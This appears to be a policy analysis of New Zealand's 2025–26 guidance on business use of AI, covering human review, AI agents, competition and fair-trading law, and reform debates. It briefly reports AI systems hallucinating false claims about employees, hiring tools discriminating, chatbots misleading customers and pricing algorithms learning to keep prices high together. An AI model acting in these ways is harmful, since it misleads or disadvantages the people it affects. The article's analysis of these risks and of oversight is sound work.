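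With generative AI, reviewers must also watch for hallucinations. AJ Park explains that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce statistically probable language, so they can make errors and answer the same question differently each time. *“Human in the Loop” in AI. Great catchphrase*, by the employment law firm Lane Neave, gives the example of an AI system reporting that an employee missed four deadlines when there were none.

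A manager can check that claim against the calendar. Bias is harder to catch this way, because each decision may look reasonable by itself and the problem appears only when someone compares many of them. A business that uses AI to assess people therefore needs to compare decisions as well as check them individually.

Reviewers also make mistakes. MBIE lists "human overreliance" on AI, along with biased systems, as a cause of unfair treatment. This overreliance is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

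### What makes human review work

New Zealand's fullest official advice on automation bias is in the Ministry for Regulation's *Responsible AI in Action*, published in May 2026 for leaders of regulatory bodies rather than for businesses. Its central point is that having a human in the process is necessary but "not sufficient on its own", because reviewers can grow too familiar with a system's outputs and people tend to defer to whatever looks authoritative, especially under time pressure.

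The Ministry for Regulation wants reviewers to understand a system well enough to question it, and to reach decisions they could defend without citing the AI's suggestion. The review process should require them to do more than confirm an output. Organisations should periodically check how reviewers behave as well as how the system performs, and people should be able to appeal to a human.

The Ministry for Regulation also says AI fits best in lower-risk work that involves no judgment about anyone's suitability. Checking a form for missing information would qualify, but BigBuild's tool would not, because its whole purpose was to judge suitability.

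AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* recommends oversight that is "active and empowered, not symbolic", with reviewers who have the authority to override the system and a clear way to escalate difficult cases. This would be hard for some employers. HRD's *AI recruitment boom puts NZ employers on legal notice* reports that human resources teams vary greatly in their ability to use AI.

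Lane Neave warns reviewers not to rely on a chatbot's account of its own reasoning, which is only more predicted text. The firm recommends instructing the tool to cite its sources, having a person check them, and keeping a record of the prompt, the output and the reviewer. It also recommends showing the employee both the prompt and the output, because the employee may know something that the file leaves out, such as a period of sick leave. This last step seems especially useful because it involves someone with a strong reason to find the error before the decision is made.

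This advice from practitioners is plausible, but none of these three sources tests whether reviewers who follow it catch more mistakes. The Ministry for Regulation cites a 2025 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, as evidence that relying on AI can weaken people's judgment, but its participants were writing essays rather than checking recommendations.

The examples in *Responsible AI in Action* have a similar gap, since neither includes how often staff found the AI to be wrong. At the Department of Conservation, an AI assistant answers staff questions about long legal and policy documents and cites the passages it used, which makes its answers easier to check. About 30 of a possible 80 to 100 staff use it repeatedly, and early feedback suggests that it saves time. Hutt City Council assumed that AI would save each person about 30 minutes a day, and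 has partly achieved this.

A business could collect that figure itself by recording how often its reviewers disagree with the system. If they never disagree in six months, either the system is excellent or the reviewers aren't really checking its output. Adding a few known errors to the review queue would help to show which. BigBuild could also have its reviewer read some of the CVs before seeing how the tool ranked them.

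### AI agents

This advice is harder to apply to AI agents. MBIE's glossary defines "agentic AI" as a system that can plan its own work, use tools, make decisions and take actions. The quickstart's rule covers "actions" as well as decisions, so it formally applies to agents. But if an agent takes 400 actions a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, a person would spend more than three hours a day approving them, and will soon stop reading them. The Ministry for Regulation offers little help here because it concentrates on AI that makes predictions or generates content.

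AI Forum New Zealand describes two looser arrangements that suit agents better. With a "human-on-the-loop", a person watches the system as it runs and can step in. With a "human-in-command", people decide how the business uses the system and judge its results over time. Both let the agent take a step before anyone has approved it, so they work best where a person can undo a mistake.

A firm could combine these models by deciding in advance which of the agent's actions need approval. An agent that helps with hiring might arrange interviews on its own, since a manager can reschedule them, but wait for approval before sending a rejection. MBIE hopes to improve the guidance as knowledge and practice develop, and it could usefully add a list of actions that should always require human approval. The list should include rejection emails, because a good applicant may have taken another job by the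 time anyone notices a mistaken rejection.

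## Voluntary guidance, binding law and the response

An employer that lets an AI agent send rejection emails to job applicants without human approval does not break any rule by ignoring MBIE's advice. But if the software rejects women because of their sex, the employer may breach the Human Rights Act 1993, even if it has never heard of the guidance.

Nobody can fine or sue a business for ignoring the guidance. It also offers no "safe harbour", or protection from liability, for businesses that follow it. MBIE states that businesses must still follow all relevant legislation. The law firm Russell McVeagh's summary, *Government's release of AI guidance for the private sector*, also describes the guidance as voluntary and meant for use alongside legal requirements.

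Following the advice may still help a business indirectly. A firm with good records can more easily show a regulator what it did, and a court deciding whether a director took reasonable care could conceivably treat official advice as a sign of what careful firms do. But records can also hurt a firm, for instance if they show it knew about a fault and did nothing.

### The laws in MBIE's table

MBIE recommends that businesses catalogue the laws that apply to each AI system, and provides a table as a starting point. The examples in the right-hand column here are illustrations and do not come from MBIE.

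| Law | Why it matters for AI, according to MBIE | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Act 1986 | AI must not restrict competition | Pricing software helps rivals raise prices together |
| Companies Act 1993 | Directors owe duties of care and diligence | A board approves a risky system without asking about it |
| Consumer Guarantees Act 1993 | Retail customers have rights | A chatbot wrongly refuses a remedy for a faulty fridge |
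| Contract and Commercial Law Act 2017 | AI must not get in the way of contracts and transactions | An AI agent orders the wrong goods |
| Fair Trading Act 1986 | Businesses must not mislead people through AI or about it | A chatbot promises refunds that the shop does not give |
| Human Rights Act 1993 and Bill of Rights Act 1990 | Discrimination on protected grounds; civil and political rights | A hiring tool marks down women |
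| Privacy Act 2020 | Personal information may go into or come out of AI | Staff paste a customer's file into a chatbot |
| Copyright Act 1994 and Designs Act 1953 | Ownership and licensing of outputs, datasets and algorithms | A generated picture copies an artist's work |
| Media law, including the Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015 | People may use AI to make or share abusive or unlawful material | Somebody makes a humiliating fake video of a colleague |

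The table lists laws but describes their requirements only very briefly and doesn't give the penalties. Duncan Cotterill reminds clients that they still need to understand all their legal obligations. Some of the listed laws are also less relevant to businesses than their inclusion suggests. The Bill of Rights Act, for example, binds the government and bodies that perform public functions, so it seldom applies to an ordinary company.

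The most surprising gap is employment law, since MBIE's main example of bias is about hiring, though MBIE does say that other laws may apply. *What the Commerce Commission's Guidance Means for Employers* (Strydom, 2026) says that employment law has long held employers responsible for dismissals, warnings and restructures, however they reach the decision. A manager who dismisses someone on a chatbot's advice therefore has to justify the dismissal in the usual way.

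### The Appliance Alliance

MBIE uses a second fictional case, the Appliance Alliance, to show how existing law binds businesses. Three mid-sized companies dominate the market for smart thermostats. Each decides separately to buy the same product, AI Price Software, which takes non-public pricing data from all three and uses a shared algorithm to recommend the best price for each thermostat model.

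At first, prices stabilise and profits improve. Six months later, market analysts notice that all three brands' prices are rising together and staying high even when demand is low. The Commerce Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, opens an inquiry, and the companies turn out to be "at risk of breaching" section 30 of the Commerce Act. They stop using the software, explain the problem to customers, write procurement guidelines and train staff to report anything irregular.

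The guidance did not create this legal risk, and the companies could not have avoided it by following the advice on governance or record-keeping. But whether they broke the law is less certain than the case suggests.

Section 30, as it appears in the New Zealand Parliament's *Commerce (Cartels and Other Matters) Amendment Act 2017*, makes it illegal to enter into or act on a contract, arrangement or understanding that contains a "cartel provision". In essence, a cartel provision is a term between competitors that fixes prices, restricts output or divides up a market. The Commission would therefore have to prove both that prices rose and that the thermostat companies had some kind of agreement.

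An "understanding" is the loosest kind of agreement that competition law covers. In *Lodge Real Estate v Commerce Commission* (2020), a case about estate agents, the Supreme Court looked for a consensus that leads each party to expect the others to act in a particular way. Nobody has to sign anything, but two firms that only watch and respond to each other's prices do not have an understanding.

### Does sharing a tool count?

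Whether the thermostat companies reached a consensus depends on what each one knew, which MBIE leaves out. Using the same product is not enough by itself, so a consensus is hard to find if each company believed it was buying a private forecasting tool and had no idea that its rivals used it.

The case against the companies would be much stronger if each knew that its rivals were supplying confidential data and expected those rivals to follow the recommendations. Lawyers call this a "hub and spoke" cartel, because the competitors coordinate through a central party instead of talking to each other. According to the Commerce Commission's *Navigating the rise of AI* (2025), competitors who agree to use a pricing algorithm that leads to cartel conduct are liable under section 30 "in the usual way". Russell McVeagh's *AI and price fixing* had predicted that the Commission would treat an agreement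 to use the same algorithm as cartel conduct.

A 2019 High Court case against GE Milfos International provides some New Zealand precedent. The court found that competitors who agreed to price with the same formulae had fixed prices. The Appliance Alliance differs because MBIE describes three separate decisions and no agreement.

The Commission has an argument for holding companies liable even if they did not know what their software was doing. Under section 90 of the Commerce Act, a business is responsible for the conduct of its agents, and the algorithm might count as an agent that enters into arrangements for the firm. The Commission calls this only "arguable". An agreement also needs at least two sides, so if three firms used the same software, a court would have to decide whether it acted as three agents reaching an understanding or as one supplier giving similar advice to three customers.

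MBIE also describes this type of breach as a criminal offence that can lead to prison, but the offence in section 82B requires an intention to fix prices, restrict output or divide a market. A company that did not know about the collusion would be at greater risk of civil penalties than of criminal conviction.

Two poster sellers in Britain formed an ordinary cartel when they agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon. They used software to adjust their prices because doing it by hand took too much work. The American case against RealPage, which makes software for landlords, is closer to the Appliance Alliance. The Commission recounts that in January 2025 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage and six large landlords over software that let landlords share confidential data and charge similar rents.

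The hardest case is a pricing algorithm that teaches itself to coordinate with competitors who don't share its supplier. Russell McVeagh describes this as a grey area and mentions a 2018 University of Bologna study in which competing pricing algorithms learned, in simulations, to keep prices high without communicating.

### The clause that Cabinet left out

A month after MBIE published the guidance, its competition officials described the law as less settled. MBIE's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025), written to help ministers reform the Commerce Act, calls it "unclear" whether firms are liable for anti-competitive conduct that AI or pricing algorithms facilitate. It adds that the Act may already cover such conduct, but that businesses could wrongly assume it does not.

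MBIE compared two reforms. The first would confirm that the Act's prohibitions apply to AI's conduct on a business's behalf, just as they apply to an employee's. The second would ban "concerted practices", in which competitors coordinate without reaching an agreement. MBIE rated the second as more effective but preferred the first because it was simpler and more certain. Most submitters, particularly major law firms, opposed the ban on concerted practices and warned that it could deter legitimate business. Several consumer advocates, economists and smaller firms supported it.

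In August 2025 Cabinet agreed to the first reform, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported as a plan to close a "potential loophole". But in a December 2025 paper, *Commerce (Promoting Competition and Other Matters) Amendment Bill* (Office of the Minister of Commerce and Consumer Affairs, 2026), the minister told colleagues that the Bill would not include the change yet because officials needed to do more work on it. The select committee's summary in New Zealand Parliament's text of the Bill lists no clause on AI either. MPs began the second reading on 30 July 2026 but did not finish it that day, according to New Zealand Parliament's progress page for the Bill (2026).

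The missing clause would make the thermostat companies responsible for what their software did, but the Commission would still have to show that the software's conduct amounted to an understanding. Only the ban on concerted practices would have addressed that problem directly.

### What the Commerce Commission added in November 2026

On 18 November 2026 the Commerce Commission published its own AI guidance for businesses. The guidance did not change the law either, but the Commission can take businesses to court, so its reading of the law deserves more attention than most. Xinhua's *New Zealand regulator issues AI guidance for businesses* (2026) quotes the deputy chair, Anne Callinan: "Using AI does not shift that accountability and responsibility."

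The Commission's guidance on pricing tools is more specific than MBIE's. According to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026), the Commission warns that buying a tool from an independent technology provider does not automatically protect a business from liability. Before signing up, the buyer should ask what data the tool uses, whether competitors' information affects its recommendations, how it produces them, and whether it keeps different businesses' data separate. Staff should then review and challenge the recommendations.

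Any of the thermostat companies could have discovered the problem by asking those questions, but after hearing the answers it could no longer have used ignorance as a defence. A company that keeps using the tool after learning that it draws on rivals' confidential data is in a much worse position than one that never suspected. Bell Gully identified common pricing software and shared non-public data as recurring risk factors in overseas cases, interest.co.nz reports, and the Appliance Alliance had both.

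For most small firms, the advice on the Fair Trading Act matters more. The Commission warns about chatbots that mislead customers, AI-written claims that the business cannot support, invented reviews, and fake endorsements. It also warns about "AI washing" (exaggerating how much AI a product contains or what it can do). If a hire company's chatbot tells customers there is no charge for damaged equipment, the company may be responsible for that statement. The Commission cites a Canadian case in which a tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave them wrong information about discounted fares.

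News Wire reports these maximum penalties from the Commission's guidance:

| Act | Individual | Business |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Trading Act | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Commerce Act | $500,000 per breach, and up to seven years in prison for cartel conduct | The greatest of $10 million, three times the commercial gain, or 10% of turnover |

Each breach of the Fair Trading Act may bring its own penalty. But the Commission's remit does not cover everyone AI can harm. Strydom notes that the Commission's guidance does not mention employees and creates no new duty towards them.

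### The argument for having no AI Act

The government argues that New Zealand does not need a general AI law for now. It says that existing law is "technology-neutral" and so already covers AI, that uncertainty about the rules makes businesses slow to adopt AI, and that guidance reduces this uncertainty. This is an argument for the light-touch policy in the Strategy, and someone could reject it and still find the guidance useful.

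The first premise is mostly right, because a false claim can mislead a customer whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. *Algorithmic collusion and AI cartels*, a Bell Gully briefing (Shewan, Crowther and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that competition law applies to automated systems as well as to human decisions. *The cautious optimism of New Zealand's antitrust regulator in tackling AI* (Panichi, 2025) reports that in July 2025 competition officials considered existing laws adequate for algorithmic collusion, although they were waiting to see how AI laws worked elsewhere.

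The obvious objection is the gap around "understandings". Defenders of the policy can reply that this gap is older than AI, since competitors have always been able to signal prices to each other without agreeing on anything. They can add that amending the Commerce Act would be a better way to close it than a general AI Act, which would miss companies that signal prices through price lists. This is a good reply, but it depends on the government making such amendments, and the modest one that Cabinet approved in August 2025 was still missing from the Bill a year later.

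A more serious objection is about timing. The Commission explains in *Q and As AI webinar* that the Commerce Act and the Fair Trading Act deal with conduct after it has occurred, whereas newer AI and digital laws overseas set rules beforehand. Acting afterwards works fairly well when the victim notices the harm and a regulator can put it right, but less well for a rejected job applicant, who may never suspect discrimination. A law that required testing before use could protect her without a complaint. However, careful employers would also have to do the tests, even if their tools were harmless.

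The 2021 survey that Collins cited gave the second premise some support. But most larger organisations have since adopted AI anyway, so uncertainty can hardly have stopped them, though it may still matter to small firms.

Uncertainty is also a weak reason to avoid legislation, because a clear statute would reduce it too and, unlike guidance, could settle a disputed point. The best reply is that a statute reduces uncertainty only once people know what it means, and until then a broad new law would raise new questions. MBIE made the same point about concerted practices, where it expected uncertainty until courts had worked out the boundaries. In a 2025 open letter, AI experts called on the government to regulate, but they were addressing national policy rather than the quality of MBIE's advice to businesses.

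The third premise is true of simple questions. An owner unaware that the Fair Trading Act applies to chatbots can learn this from MBIE's table in a minute. On hard questions, MBIE can only point to a risk, as it does with the thermostat companies, because only a court or Parliament can give a final answer. The Commission's advice on pricing tools is more useful to a buyer, but it came 16 months later.

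The argument therefore works better against a single AI Act than against new law in general. Rules for particular problems, such as the privacy code on biometrics, fit the light-touch approach well enough. News Wire quotes Callinan as saying that policymakers and regulators will keep considering whether businesses need "additional regulatory tools or safeguards".

### Verdicts on the guidance itself

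Law firms welcomed the guidance cautiously. AJ Park called it "long-awaited" and expected businesses to welcome the government's initiative, but warned that some uncertainty would remain and that it was unclear how well the advice would keep up with AI. Duncan Cotterill cautioned about the work of putting the advice into practice. Bell Gully, writing about the Strategy, said the light-touch approach makes it critical for businesses to know how current laws apply to AI.

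None of these client notes includes a test of whether the advice works. In a more thorough assessment, a March 2026 paper, Bocacao, Knott and Lensen of Victoria University of Wellington compared official guidance documents and found parts of the business guidance better than the government's guidance for the public service. However, public servants have an employer that can require them to follow its guidance, while private businesses are free to disregard MBIE's.

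There is little evidence about how many businesses use the guidance. In November 2026 MyHR, a company that sells human resources services, reported that 5.7% of the firms it tracked had an AI policy, while as many as 87% of workplaces used AI. These figures do not measure the effect of the guidance, because a firm may have copied its policy from another source and a sole trader may follow MBIE's advice without writing a policy. MyHR also has a commercial interest in firms feeling that they need one. MBIE has said it is considering what further support would help small businesses use AI responsibly.

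### After the 2026 election

The opposition Labour Party promised in September 2026 to create an AI office, but the election has left it without a clear way to do so. In the final count of 27 November, the governing coalition of National, Act and New Zealand First won 65 of the 130 seats, Labour and its likely partners won 58, and the Opportunity Party won seven (MacManus, 2026, *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*). Even with Opportunity's support, Labour's side would have 65 seats, one short of a majority.

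The coalition is also one seat short of a majority, so Prime Minister Christopher Luxon needs the Opportunity party to stay in power, as Reuters reported in *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026). The coalition went into the election with the light-touch approach, and any change now depends on what the parties agree.
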